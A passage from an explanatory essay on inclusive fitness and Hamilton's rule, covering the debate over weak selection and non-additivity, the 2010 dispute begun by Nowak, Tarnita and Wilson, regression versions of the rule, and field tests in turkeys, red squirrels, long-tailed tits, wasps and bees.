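| Mixing (m) | Cost | Benefit | Relatedness needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | -0.50 | 4.50 | None |
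| 0.5 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.78 |

With complete mixing, selection favours cooperation even among non-relatives because synergy adds more to a cooperator's fitness than cooperating takes away. Less mixing makes neighbours more closely related, which would normally favour cooperation, but it also raises the relatedness that cooperation requires. In Wild and West's simulations the second effect is larger, so higher relatedness hinders cooperation.

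This shows that biologists can use Hamilton's rule to analyse synergy, as Wild and West intended. It gives less support to the idea that animals are maximizers, because we can use the condition to work out which behaviour will be more common, but not whether each animal is doing the best it can.

### Fisher's microscope

Birch expects critics to find the appeal to weak selection ad hoc, since it justifies two doubtful assumptions, additivity and actor's control, with a third. He replies that Hamilton and his followers have an independent reason to focus on small mutations. They want to explain complex adaptations, which they think arise through many small improvements. Hamilton called himself "a Darwinian gradualist for most of the issues of evolutionary change".

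The argument for gradualism comes from Fisher, who compared adaptation to focusing a microscope. Someone who does not know which way to turn the knob has a 50 per cent chance of improving the focus with a very small turn. A large turn may overshoot even in the right direction.

Overshooting is more likely when a mutation affects many traits at once. In Fisher's geometric model, each trait is a dimension, and a mutation moves the organism a certain distance in a random direction. The mutation improves the organism if it leaves it closer to the optimum. With two traits, a mutation one-tenth as large as the distance to the optimum is an improvement 48 per cent of the time, and one as large as that distance is an improvement 33 per cent of the time. With 25 traits, the figures are about 40 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

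The geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that a mutation must also survive while it is rare. In a finite population, chance eliminates many beneficial mutations, especially those with small effects. Large mutations are less likely to be beneficial, but the beneficial ones are more likely to spread.

H. Allen Orr combined the two arguments by following a population through a series of mutations. While the population is still far from the optimum, the mutations that spread are typically much larger than Fisher thought. They become smaller as the population gets closer and the risk of overshooting grows. Orr (1999), in *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation*, concluded that adaptation often involves a modest number of genetic factors with large effects and a greater number with smaller ones. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* reports that the measured effects of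 more than 3,000 genome regions in plants and stickleback fish closely match the distribution Orr predicted.

Scott and Wild (2023), in *How to make an inclusive-fitness model*, use similar evidence to argue that strongly non-additive cases will be rare. They suggest that even the difference between a breeder and a helper may depend on many genes that each slightly change the probability of helping. Where effects are non-additive, they think looking for a quantity that one animal maximizes may be a "red herring". The outcome then depends on several animals with conflicting interests, which makes it a question for game theory.

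Birch's reply seems to answer the charge that assuming weak selection is ad hoc, but it doesn't show that the assumption is generally true. Orr's correction makes the assumption more plausible near an optimum than at the start of adaptation, when a new social behaviour may depend on a few large mutations. Doubts about that early stage matter less for the claim that organisms at equilibrium are maximizers, because the claim concerns only the end of the process.

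However, a population can resist every small mutation and still be vulnerable to a large one. Suppose that nobody helps, b and c are both one, r is 0.5, and two helpers who meet each gain an additional two offspring. A rare mutant that helps with probability δ has an advantage of δ² - 0.5δ. This is negative if δ is 0.01, so selection removes the mutant. But if δ is one, the advantage is 0.5, so a mutant that always helps will spread. Under weak selection, we can show that the animals can't do better by changing slightly, but not that they have the best behaviour available.

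### Using inclusive fitness as an approximation

Mainly for practical reasons, Levin and Grafen recommend that field biologists treat additive inclusive fitness as an approximation and watch for signs that it is failing. Suppose birds that neither help nor receive help raise four young, helpers raise three, and birds that receive help raise seven. If the birds are otherwise alike, c is one and b is three. If helpers and recipients are full siblings, rb - c is 0.5, so selection favours helping.

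A biologist who counted only each bird's own young would find that helpers do worse than the other birds. To discover that an allele for helping was spreading, the biologist would have to know which recipients of help also carried the allele, and fieldworkers seldom have this information.

The approximation works best when genetic differences account for little of the variation in how organisms act on any one occasion. Levin and Grafen expect this to be normal near an equilibrium, but less common after a recent change in the environment. They advise biologists to look for partners that both behave unusually on the same occasion more often than chance would predict. Such a pattern may mean that each organism has inherited one of a few fixed strategies. Inclusive fitness can then give the wrong answer if payoffs are also strongly non-additive. They think this is most likely in bacteria, where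 single genes more often determine a behaviour.

Lehmann and Rousset defend weak selection by comparing it to Newtonian mechanics, an approximation that was good enough to land people on the moon. But engineers can calculate the error in Newton's equations, while biologists usually can't calculate the error in inclusive fitness. Levin and Grafen suspect that the errors depend on genetic details and follow no useful pattern, though they acknowledge that nobody has done the relevant work. They also concede that field studies usually assume that animals maximize inclusive fitness and use that assumption to test other hypotheses. Testing the assumption would require genetic information that biologists lack.

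### A standard for improvement

Gradualism also supports Birch's more modest use of inclusive fitness, as a standard for judging whether a change in a trait is an improvement. He imagines selection acting on different parts of an animal's behaviour in turn, as in this invented example with a full sibling:

| Change in behaviour | Own offspring | Sibling's offspring | Inclusive fitness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
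| Finds more food for itself | +0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Gives some food to its sibling | -0.10 | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Gives the same food with less effort | +0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |

Selection favours all three changes, and each increases the animal's inclusive fitness. The second change reduces the animal's own reproduction and is the only one that increases its sibling's, so neither could be the quantity that selection increases with every change.

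The standard compares a mutant with the animals that are normal at the time, so a series of improvements need not leave the population better off. For example, each small step towards selfishness in the altruism game with random pairs is an improvement by this standard.

Having a standard does not imply that animals will meet it, so Birch can accept the standard while doubting that selection reliably produces the best phenotype. Complex adaptations show that improvements have accumulated in at least some cases, but a lineage may stop improving long before it reaches an optimum.

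## The dispute begun by Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson in 2010

Birch wrote his defence of inclusive fitness during a dispute that began in August 2010, when Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson published *The evolution of eusociality* in *Nature*. They argued that biologists don't need inclusive fitness and would do better with ordinary population genetics and game theory. In eusocial species, which include ants, termites and some bees and wasps, some adults give up part or all of their own reproduction to raise the young of others. Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita are mathematical biologists. E. O. Wilson was an authority on ants who had once been a leading supporter of Hamilton's explanation of sterile workers (Woodford 2019, *Evaluating inclusive fitness*).

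### The case against inclusive fitness

Nowak and colleagues compared two ways of working out which behaviour selection favours. In what they call standard natural selection theory, a modeller specifies who interacts with whom, calculates how many offspring each individual has, and sees which behaviour becomes more common. This works for any strength of selection. They argued that the other method, an inclusive fitness calculation, is correct only if selection is weak, all interactions are between two individuals and their effects add up, and the population has one of a few simple structures.

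In one example from their supplement, three individuals can each work on a task at a cost c, and each gains b only if all three work. One worker's effort therefore benefits another only if the third also works, so we can't credit the benefit to a single actor. In another example, each individual has two tags, and those who share more tags interact more. Individuals sometimes copy the tags and behaviour of successful ones, so how much any two of them interact changes over time. Multiplying an average benefit by an average relatedness doesn't work in this case, because pairs that interact more may also be more similar than average.

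Where its assumptions hold, inclusive fitness theory gives the same condition for a trait to spread as equations for gene frequencies do, so Nowak and colleagues called inclusive fitness an "unnecessary detour". Their conclusion follows if its only purpose is to calculate the outcome of selection. But behavioural ecologists mainly use it to describe what an animal's behaviour achieves, which equations for gene frequencies don't describe.

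Nowak and colleagues also claimed that "Hamilton's rule almost never holds". They found that in many models with weak selection, cooperation spreads when some quantity exceeds c/b, but that this quantity is usually not relatedness. In Taylor's model of patches, for example, the quantity is one divided by the number of females on a patch, not the average relatedness there. The rule does hold in that model if we measure relatedness against local competitors, as Queller did. Nowak and colleagues knew of this solution but argued that it fails in more complicated populations, such as the one with tags.

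Nowak and colleagues pointed out that eusociality has rarely evolved in insects. About 70,000 known species of parasitoid wasps and related insects have the same sex-determination system as ants and bees, but none is eusocial. Clonal animals have the highest possible relatedness, yet gall-making aphids are the only major group of them known to have become eusocial. However, all the groups with surviving species at an early stage of eusociality build or occupy nests that they can defend. Nowak and colleagues concluded that the advantage of a defensible nest causes eusociality, and that colony members are closely related because offspring stay at home. This evidence shows that high relatedness is not enough for eusociality to evolve, but Hamilton's rule already implies that, since a large r does not favor altruism if b is too small.

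### Daughters that stay in the nest

The paper's own model begins with a solitary insect whose daughters all leave the nest. A mutant allele gives each daughter a probability q of staying to work for her mother instead of breeding. A queen with enough workers can stay in the nest, where she lays eggs faster and lives longer. The allele spreads if its carriers start new nests faster than solitary females do.

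In the simplest version, the insects reproduce asexually, and the queen benefits only once the colony reaches a certain size. A solitary female has daughters at rate b₀ and dies at rate d₀. For the queen of a large enough colony, these rates are b and d, so b is a birth rate here and not Hamilton's benefit. The allele can spread for some value of q only if

b > k(b₀ - d₀ + d)

where k depends on the colony size at which the benefits begin. In their numerical examples, Nowak and colleagues use b₀ = 0.5 and d₀ = 0.1 per day, and d = 0.01 for a queen with enough workers. With these values, the condition requires the following:

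| Colony size at which benefits begin, including the queen | k | Queen's birth rate, compared with a solitary female's |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 2 | more than 1.6 times |
| 3 | 9 | more than 7.4 times |
| 4 | 28 | more than 23 times |
| 5 | 76 | more than 62 times |

A fuller version adds crowding and worker deaths. If benefits begin at three members and the queen's birth rate rises eightfold, selection favors the allele when q is between about 0.36 and 0.9. Below that range, colonies seldom become large enough for the queen to benefit, and above it too few daughters leave to found new colonies.

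Nowak and colleagues also modelled the genetics of ants, bees and wasps, with a recessive allele for staying. This allele can invade a solitary population only if q is above about 0.7, but once common it can persist at values down to about 0.26. They suggest this helps explain why eusociality has evolved so rarely but is so successful where it exists. They concluded that relatedness "does not drive the evolution of eusociality" in their model, and that workers are like "robots" built by the queen rather than independent agents.

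Inclusive fitness gives the asexual condition for a colony of two a simple interpretation. When the allele is rare and few daughters stay, b/(b₀ - d₀ + d) is the value of a queen with one worker, measured in solitary nests. If a daughter leaves, there are two solitary nests, hers and her mother's, so she should stay only if the colony is worth more than two. Relatedness doesn't appear in this condition because an asexual female is equally related to her own young and her mother's.

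In a diploid species, the threshold is still two if the mother mates with one male, because a daughter's relatedness to both her own young and her full siblings is one-half. But if each of the mother's young has a different father, the siblings' relatedness is one-quarter, and the colony has to be worth more than three solitary nests. The 2010 model can't show that relatedness is unimportant, because its workers always help their own mother, who has mated only once.

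Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, changed the model to allow lower relatedness and found that relatedness then affects whether eusociality evolves. They also argued that workers can have evolutionary interests that conflict with the queen's. A diploid mother's relatedness is one-half to her own young and one-quarter to her grandchildren, so she benefits from a daughter staying if the colony is worth more than 1.5 solitary nests, while the daughter benefits from staying only if it is worth more than two. Between these values, selection favours genes in mothers that keep daughters at home and genes in daughters that make them leave, so it is misleading to call the workers robots.

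Nowak and Allen (2015) replied in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant for the Evolution of Eusociality*, accusing Liao and colleagues of distorting the 2010 paper and modelling hypothetical phenomena. In *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) understood them to be saying that the 2010 paper was never meant to say that relatedness is unimportant, only that other factors determine which species become eusocial when relatedness is high and constant. Queller and colleagues replied that this is "completely obvious from Hamilton's rule". If they read Nowak and Allen correctly, the two sides no longer disagreed much about what the model implies for relatedness.

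### The replies of 2011 and the question of what is maximized

*Nature* published five critical letters in March 2011, one of them signed by 137 biologists. Its signatories said that the 2010 arguments rested on "a misunderstanding of evolutionary theory and a misrepresentation of the empirical literature" (quoted in Birch and Okasha 2015). They also claimed that inclusive fitness is "as general as the genetical theory of natural selection itself" and that biologists had tested it in many contexts. Other biologists published longer rebuttals elsewhere.

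In *Nowak et al. reply*, Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson (2011) said they had never argued that relatedness was unimportant, and they accepted that recognizing kin can lead to cooperation. They admitted an error about how bees feed their young but conceded nothing about the theory. They objected that nobody had offered a clear mathematical statement of "what should be maximized and for which process", and concluded that the claim that evolution maximizes inclusive fitness had no support.

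Grafen's optimization program of 2006 stated what should be maximized. The 2011 reply doesn't cite his paper, and it wrongly claims that nobody had said what that was.

The demand to know "for which process" is harder to meet. Grafen's model covers only one generation at a time and requires additivity. As Birch points out, Grafen acknowledged in the 2006 paper that "fundamental theory on the non-additive case can hardly yet begin". A fairer criticism would have been that nobody had stated a maximand for social behaviour in general. Lehmann and Rousset's later proof specifies the process, but it shows that individuals maximize their own inclusive fitness only under weak selection.

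### A version of Hamilton's rule that always holds

The claim that the theory is completely general relies on the regression version of Hamilton's rule. The biologist David Queller introduced it in *A general model for kin selection* (1992), and Gardner, West and Wild's *The genetical theory of kin selection* (2011) is a standard reference for it. Give each organism a score p of 1 if it is an altruist and 0 if it is not, and let q be its partner's score. We then choose w₀, B and C so that the formula

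w₀ - Cp + Bq

comes as close as possible to each organism's actual number of offspring, w. "As close as possible" means that the sum of the squared errors is as small as it can be. B and C are partial regression coefficients, and if transmission is fair, altruism becomes more common exactly when rB > C.

To see why this always works, take the earlier population of sixteen, in which half the organisms are altruists and r is 0.5. Give its members the payoffs of the synergy game, with b = 4, c = 1 and a loss of 1.5 for each of two altruists who meet. The best fit has B = 3.25 and C = 1.75:

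| Organism | Partner | Number | Actual payoff | Fitted payoff |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Altruist | Altruist | 6 | 1.50 | 1.69 |
| Altruist | Selfish | 2 | -1.00 | -1.56 |
| Selfish | Altruist | 2 | 4.00 | 3.44 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 6 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The formula is wrong for every organism, but fitting it by least squares makes the errors cancel within each type. It therefore gives the correct averages, 0.875 for altruists and 1 for selfish organisms. The difference, -0.125, equals rB - C. The same would happen with any other payoffs.

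In *Limitations of inclusive fitness* (2013), Allen, Nowak and Wilson objected that a rule that always holds neither predicts nor explains evolutionary change. Birch agrees that the rule is close to a tautology and compares it to the statement that a candidate wins a US presidential election if and only if they win more than 269 electoral votes. We can't use a state-by-state breakdown of the results to predict the winner, because anyone who has the breakdown already knows who won. Similarly, a biologist needs to know every organism's genotype and number of offspring to calculate B and C exactly, and this information is enough to show which type did better.

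We also cannot safely use the coefficients from one generation to predict later change, because in games like this one B and C depend on how common altruists are.

In 2017 Nowak and others claimed in a paper's title that the general form of Hamilton's rule "makes no predictions and cannot be tested empirically". Whether Hamilton's rule is testable depends on how one defines its terms. In *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*, van Veelen (2018) contrasts the regression method with a counterfactual method, which defines the cost and benefit as what would change if the actor behaved differently.

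Hamilton's rule can fail a test if we define costs and benefits as the effects of an action, but not if we define them by regression. In the synergy game, when altruists are very rare, half of an altruist's partners are altruists. If an altruist with an altruistic partner became selfish, it would gain 2.5 and its partner would lose 2.5. With a selfish partner, it would gain 1 and the partner would lose 4. The average cost of altruism is therefore 1.75 and the average benefit 3.25. Altruism spreads even though rb - c is -0.125, so the rule fails under the first definition.

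### Hangers-on

Allen and colleagues also argued that the regression coefficients can mislead about causes. They imagined a "hanger-on" trait that makes its bearers seek out partners with high fitness. Fit organisms then tend to have hangers-on as partners, so the regression makes it look as if the hangers-on had helped them.

Suppose that eight of sixteen organisms are hangers-on. In each group of eight, four hold good territories and have three offspring, while the other four have one. Nobody's behaviour affects anyone's reproduction. The four fortunate hangers-on pair up with one another. Two of the unfortunate ones find fortunate ordinary partners, and the last two are left with each other. The remaining ordinary organisms also pair up. The average numbers of offspring are:

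| | Partner is a hanger-on | Partner is ordinary |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hanger-on | 2.33 (6 organisms) | 1.00 (2 organisms) |
| Ordinary organism | 3.00 (2 organisms) | 1.67 (6 organisms) |

In both rows, having a hanger-on as a partner is associated with 1.33 more offspring, so B = 1.33. In both columns, being a hanger-on is associated with 0.67 fewer, so C = 0.67. With r = 0.5, hanging on looks like a behavior that helps relatives and reduces one's own offspring, even though it does neither.

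Birch accepts that B and C don't measure causes here, but defends the regression rule as an "organizing framework", a way to classify explanations of why a trait has spread. If C is positive, selection can spread the trait only if rB is larger, so the explanation must include some reason why relatives benefit. If C is negative and rB isn't positive, the trait spreads because it is good for the actor. Some traits benefit both the actor and its relatives. If a trait spreads when rB is no greater than C, something other than selection between organisms must have spread it, such as chance, migration or mutation.

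In the hanger-on example, rB equals C. Birch's scheme therefore implies, correctly, that selection won't make the trait more common.

But a small change to the example makes Birch's scheme misclassify it. Suppose hangers-on also digest their food better, which gives each of them 0.3 more offspring. C falls to 0.37 while rB stays at 0.67, so the trait spreads. Because C is positive and rB is larger, the scheme attributes the spread to benefits to relatives that outweigh a cost to the actor, when the trait actually spreads because it is good for the actor. The framework reliably classifies explanations correctly only if B and C reflect what the behaviour does.

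Wild and West, who also define inclusive fitness with regression coefficients, avoid this problem by assuming that the social behaviour causes the differences in reproduction. They state that they are not inferring causes from the regression. A biologist who takes this approach needs other evidence, such as an experiment, that an apparent benefit is real.

Birch acknowledges other limits. Relatedness can be positive because animals recognize kin, because they don't move far or, in microbes, because genes pass between cells. The reason can affect whether a social trait is stable, so a full explanation has to include it. Birch also accepts that biologists could organize explanations in other ways, such as through multilevel selection theory, which separates selection within groups from selection between them. Price's version of that theory requires distinct groups, whereas the regression rule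 applies to any population.

### Which regression to fit

The Dutch economist Matthijs van Veelen, a longstanding critic, accepts that the regression rule always holds but argues that this is no reason to prefer it. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), he shows that one can derive a similar rule from any regression that includes a constant and a term for the organism's own genotype. All of these rules give the correct direction of selection in every population.

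We can apply three such rules to the synergy game. The first leaves out the partner and uses only the association between an organism's own type and its payoff. The second is the regression version of Hamilton's rule. The third adds a term for the interaction between two altruists, multiplied by a second relatedness, r + (1 - r)p̄, where p̄ is the proportion of altruists.

| Rule | Almost no altruists | Half altruists | Almost all altruists |
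|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Own type only | 0.25 | -0.125 | -0.50 |
| Regression version of Hamilton's rule | (0.5 × 3.50) - 1.50 = 0.25 | (0.5 × 3.25) - 1.75 = -0.125 | (0.5 × 3.00) - 2.00 = -0.50 |
| With an interaction term | (0.5 × 4) - (0.5 × 1.5) - 1 = 0.25 | (0.5 × 4) - (0.75 × 1.5) - 1 = -0.125 | (0.5 × 4) - (1 × 1.5) - 1 = -0.50 |

All three rules give the same results, but the costs and benefits stay at the actual payoffs of 4, -1.5 and 1 only in the third. In the second, B and C change with the number of altruists. Van Veelen treats such changes as a sign that someone has fitted the wrong model. He points out that the first rule always gets the direction of selection right, but nobody uses it for social behaviour because it hides the partner's effect. For the same reason, he argues, we shouldn't use the second rule when the effects of two altruists aren't additive.

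The generality of the regression rule therefore seems to be no reason to choose it over other rules that are just as general. The third rule has a practical drawback, however, since someone has to find out which terms belong in it. In a theoretical model the payoffs are known, but fieldworkers have to infer them from limited data.

Queller had proposed a rule with an interaction term in 1985, seven years before the regression version. Most supporters of inclusive fitness preferred the later version because it keeps the form rb > c. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, welcomes the return to the earlier approach but notes that the new rules don't predict the outcome of selection any more than the old one does. Their parameters can, however, describe the behaviour better. For example, if offspring number is highest at an intermediate amount of help, a curve can show the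 peak, whereas a straight line gives only a single, fairly uninformative "benefit".

### Concessions on both sides

*eLife* published van Veelen's paper together with its reviews. One reviewer called it potentially "a big step towards reconciliation in the inclusive fitness wars", because one of the theory's harshest critics was now proposing a version of Hamilton's rule. Van Veelen welcomed the prospect in his response but denied having changed his mind. He had long accepted that the original rule works when effects are additive. In 2007 he had also supplied the assumptions missing from Hamilton's argument, which went from a population's mean inclusive fitness to individuals that maximize their own. He agrees that higher relatedness leads to more cooperation in a large set of circumstances.

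On the other side, Birch grants that each of the main charges against the regression rule has some justification. The charges are that the rule is a tautology and that it neither predicts change nor explains it causally. Levin and Grafen accept that inclusive fitness is undefined to the extent that effects are strictly non-additive. The regression rule can't solve this problem, because it describes a population and doesn't provide a quantity for an individual organism to maximize.

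The two sides still disagree about how much non-additivity matters in nature. Allen cites empirical work that suggests simple linear models can't capture real cooperation, while Wild and West consider inclusive fitness a useful approximation even when effects are non-additive.

They also disagree about what field biologists should measure. Van Veelen objects that all twelve studies in a 2014 review of explicit tests of Hamilton's rule relied on the mistaken idea that the regression version could fail. He wants biologists to ask instead which version of the rule applies to which behaviour in which species. The reviewer doubted this would be practical, because fieldworkers rarely estimate even r, b and c, and the additional terms would be harder to measure.

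## Tests of Hamilton's rule in wild animals

Fieldworkers who test Hamilton's rule choose one behaviour, estimate r, b and c in a wild population, and check whether rb is greater than c. The rule can fail this test because they define b and c as effects of the behaviour. If they defined them as regression coefficients, the rule would be true of any population.

### Estimating r, b and c

Relatedness is the easiest of the three terms in Hamilton's rule to estimate. Biologists take DNA from blood or tissue and compare microsatellites, short repeated sequences whose length often differs between individuals. They then calculate how much more similar two animals are than two random members of the population. An estimate for a single pair can be far off, but an average over many pairs is usually precise.

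Benefits and costs are harder to measure because each is a difference between two numbers (Bourke 2014, *Hamilton's rule and the causes of social evolution*). The benefit is the number of offspring a recipient has with help minus the number it would have had without help. The cost is the number of offspring a helper would have had if it had not helped minus the number it has. Nobody can observe both numbers for the same individual, so fieldworkers compare animals that receive help with animals that don't, and helpers with animals that breed alone.

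Both comparisons can mislead. If animals on good territories attract more helpers, some of their extra offspring are due to the territory, and the estimate of b is too high. The number of offspring a helper would otherwise have had is even more uncertain. A helper may be too small or too low in rank to breed successfully, in which case the average lone breeder has more offspring than the helper gave up. But if only animals in good condition help, they may have given up more offspring than the average lone breeder has.

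### Courtship partners in wild turkeys

Male wild turkeys sometimes display to females in partnerships, although the subordinate males don't breed. A 1971 study in Texas became a standard example of kin selection because the researchers believed the partners were brothers. Balph, Innis and Balph, in *Kin Selection in Rio Grande Turkeys*, objected that nobody had measured the birds' relatedness. They calculated that groups of the reported number and size were very unlikely to contain only brothers.

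Krakauer (2005), in *Kin selection and cooperative courtship in wild turkeys*, returned to the question with genetic data. The average relatedness between partners was 0.42, which is between the values for half-siblings and full siblings. Sibly and Curnow (2017), in *Genetic polymorphisms between altruism and selfishness close to the Hamilton threshold*, list the other estimates in a standardized form. Converted back into offspring, they are 0.9 for the cost, which is what a male displaying alone can expect, and 6.1 for the benefit to the dominant male. Helping therefore passes easily:

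rb - c = (0.42 × 6.1) - 0.9 = 1.7

Dominant males with partners might have attracted more females than lone males even without help, so the estimated benefit may be too high. But Hamilton's rule would fail only if the true benefit were below 2.1 offspring, about a third of the estimate. The estimated cost is more likely to be too high than too low, since Sibly and Curnow describe the helpers as males that could not become dominant among their brothers.

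### Adoption by red squirrels

North American red squirrels live alone and defend their territories all year, so an adopting mother is unlikely to gain a useful companion. In *Adopting kin enhances inclusive fitness in asocial red squirrels*, Gorrell, McAdam and colleagues (2010) describe a population in Yukon, Canada, that they followed for 19 years. In 2,230 litters, they found five cases in which a mother nursed another female's young until weaning.

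All five adopters were related to the orphans they took in. Each orphaned litter had two to four nursing females nearby, only one of which was kin, so the probability that kin would make all five adoptions by chance was 1 per cent. In another 29 cases, a mother died and a nursing neighbour was available but did not adopt. Only two of those neighbours were kin.

Gorrell and colleagues estimated costs and benefits by using records from the whole population to calculate how a young squirrel's chance of surviving until spring falls as litter size increases. Their results imply a chance of about 32 per cent in a litter of two and 28 per cent in a litter of three. Suppose a mother with two young adopts an orphan whose relatedness to her is 0.125. The benefit to her inclusive fitness is 0.125 × 0.283 = 0.0353. Adoption lowers each of her own young's chance of survival by 0.0351, and her relatedness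 to each is 0.5, so the total cost is 2 × 0.5 × 0.0351 = 0.0351. The benefit exceeds the cost by 0.0002, so the adoption satisfies Hamilton's rule.

| Mother's own young | Relatedness to orphan | rb - c for adopting one | What happened |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.0441 | Adopted |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.0882 | Adopted |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.0002 | Adopted (two cases) |
| 4 | 0.368 | 0.0079 | Adopted |
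| 3 | 0.125 | -0.0217 | Did not adopt (two cases) |

The inequality has the right sign in all seven cases, but in three of the five adoptions the margin is too small to be conclusive. In the two cases with a margin of 0.0002, a cost 1 per cent higher would reverse the result, and the estimate of how litter size affects survival is much less precise than that. For the mother with four young, Gorrell and colleagues used a genetic estimate of relatedness, 0.368, with a standard error of 0.158. The family tree shows only that she was related to the orphan by at least 0.25, and at that value the rule would not favour adoption.

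The family tree traces only mothers, so it can miss relatives on the father's side. If the two females that did not adopt were related to the orphans by 0.25, the rule would have wrongly predicted that they would adopt. The study is good evidence that squirrels adopt relatives and not strangers, but weaker evidence that they adopt exactly when rb exceeds c.

### Failed breeders that help in long-tailed tits

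The long-tailed tit, a small woodland bird, loses most of its nests to predators. Birds whose nests fail early in the season try again, but some of those whose nests fail late help feed the young at another nest, usually a relative's. In *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits*, Hatchwell, Gullett and Adams (2014) tested Hamilton's rule with data from a valley in Sheffield, England, where researchers have followed about 100 breeding adults a year since 1994.

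Hatchwell and colleagues measured success in male recruits, sons that survive to breed in the valley, because most young females leave. One helper raises a young male's chance of becoming a recruit by 6.2 percentage points. The average brood has 8.9 fledglings, of which 53 per cent are male, so a helper adds 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062 = 0.292 male recruits. Its help also lets the father work less, which slightly improves his chance of living to breed again. Helping reduces the helper's own chance of survival by an estimated 0.23. Hatchwell and colleagues multiplied each effect by the helper's relatedness to the young concerned:

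| Effect of one helper | Male recruits | Helper's relatedness to them | Weighted effect |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On the brood it feeds | +0.292 | 0.16 | +0.0467 |
| On the father's breeding next year | +0.013 | 0.20 × 0.48 | +0.0012 |
| On its own breeding next year | -0.0598 | 0.48 | -0.0287 |

A bird's relatedness to the young in its own nest is 0.48 rather than 0.5 because other males father a few of them. The benefits, 0.0479, exceed the cost, 0.0287, so Hamilton's rule holds.

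The figure of 0.23 for lost survival needed an indirect argument, because helpers appear to live longer. Of the failed breeders that became helpers, 56 per cent survived to the next breeding season, compared with 24 per cent of those that had a close relative with an active nest but did not help. Hatchwell and colleagues think the non-helpers were in poor condition, since they had also started breeding later. The non-helpers made up 42 per cent of the birds that had a chance to help.

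A third group had no relative to help, and 56 per cent of them survived. Hatchwell and colleagues assume that 42 per cent of this group were also in poor condition and survived at the same rate of 24 per cent. The other 58 per cent must then have survived at a rate of 79 per cent, since (0.42 × 0.24) + (0.58 × 0.79) = 0.56. If helpers would otherwise have survived at this higher rate, helping costs them 0.79 - 0.56 = 0.23.

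This reconstruction matters more for whether helping is altruistic than for whether it satisfies Hamilton's rule. If helping had no cost, the rule would hold even more easily. The rule would fail only if helping reduced survival by 0.38. Birds in good condition would then need a 94 per cent chance of surviving the year without helping, in a species that loses about half its adults annually. The evidence on the benefit is weaker, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the extra recruits runs from 0.11 to 0.53. At the lower end, the total benefit would be only 0.019, which is less than the cost.

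The tits do come close to meeting the assumption of additivity, because each extra helper raises a young male's chance of becoming a recruit by roughly the same amount. Morinay, Woodward and colleagues (2025), in *Ecological and demographic drivers of kin‐directed cooperation in a social bird*, review 30 years of work on the same population. They report that the chance is 16 per cent with no helpers, and 22, 28, 35 and 43 per cent with one to four.

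### Wasps, bees and the overall count

A female paper wasp can start a nest alone or join another founding female, often a relative. Young females of some bees can nest alone or stay to guard or work in a shared nest. The following estimates, converted back from Sibly and Curnow's list, include two failures:

| Species and behaviour | r | b | c | rb - c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Carpenter bee *Xylocopa sulcatipes*, guarding a shared nest in 1986 | 1 | 4.02 | 1.46 | +2.6 |
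| Paper wasp *Polistes fuscatus*, joining one other female | 0.57 | 22.08 | 12.20 | +0.4 |
| Paper wasp *Polistes annularis*, joining a nest in 1977 | 0.50 | -1.33 | 3.41 | -4.1 |
| Sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, working in a nest | 1 | 1.09 | 3.50 | -2.4 |

For the bees, r is one, which means that a helper is as closely related to the young she helps raise as to her own.

The result often depends on the year or the size of the group. In the carpenter bee, guarding satisfied Hamilton's rule in 1986 but not in 1987, when fewer bees lost their nests to others and nesting alone was safer. In *P. annularis*, shared nests did badly in 1977, a drought year. In 1978, joining satisfied the rule in groups of two or three females but not in larger ones. Joining also failed the test in *P. fuscatus* in groups of three to nine. The researchers who studied the sweat bee suggested that queens manipulate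 their daughters into working, though Bourke cites evidence against manipulation as a general explanation for how such societies began.

Bourke found twelve studies that had estimated all three quantities in natural populations. In ten, the behaviour was altruistic, because it reduced the actor's own reproduction. Helping satisfied Hamilton's rule in five of the ten and in some years or group sizes in three more. It made no difference in one, and it did not satisfy the rule in the sweat bee. The other two studies found a benefit to relatives at no cost: lace bugs that lay eggs in another female's brood, and salamander larvae that avoid eating their kin.

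Bourke concludes that the evidence strongly confirms the rule's predictions. In the twelve studies, altruism did usually occur where its estimated benefits to relatives outweighed its cost. But the sample is small, eight of the studies are of bees and wasps, and biologists mostly choose species already known for helping.

If helping satisfies Hamilton's rule by a wide margin, selection should leave no lone breeders to compare with the helpers. Sibly and Curnow modelled one possible explanation for why lone breeders persist, in which selection maintains both an allele for altruism and an allele for selfishness. This happens only when rb is close to c. For bees and wasps that give up all their own reproduction to help their sisters, b would have to be about 1.3 to 1.4 times c. None of the eleven field estimates they examined fell in the range where they expected both alleles to persist.

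It seems more likely that helpers and lone breeders have different options. Sibly and Curnow mention bee-eaters that help after relatives have destroyed their nests, and female insects that are small because they got little food when young. If so, the success of lone breeders is a poor guide to what helpers gave up, and some published costs are probably too high. Even the sweat bee might satisfy Hamilton's rule if we knew how well a typical worker would have done breeding alone.

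Comparisons across species avoid this difficulty, although they test less of the rule. Green, Freckleton and Hatchwell (2016) compared 36 species in *Variation in helper effort among cooperatively breeding bird species* and found that helpers do a larger share of the work in species where they are more closely related to the young. Bourke reviews studies showing that sociality evolved more readily in groups where females mate with few males, which keeps relatedness high. In aphids, however, relatedness doesn't predict which of the species studied became eusocial. Kramer and Meunier note that biologists have tested the effect of relatedness much more often than the equally important effects of costs and benefits.

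### Help that benefits the helper

Helping can also evolve because it increases the helper's own reproduction. The cost c is then negative, and Hamilton's rule can hold even when r is zero. Male lance-tailed manakins, small tropical birds, court females in pairs much as turkeys do, and the dominant male gets almost all the matings. According to *Adaptive advantages of cooperative courtship for subordinate male lance-tailed manakins* (2007), subordinates are unrelated to their partners and rarely father chicks while subordinate. They gain reproductive benefits later, so a study that ended too soon would have recorded only a cost.

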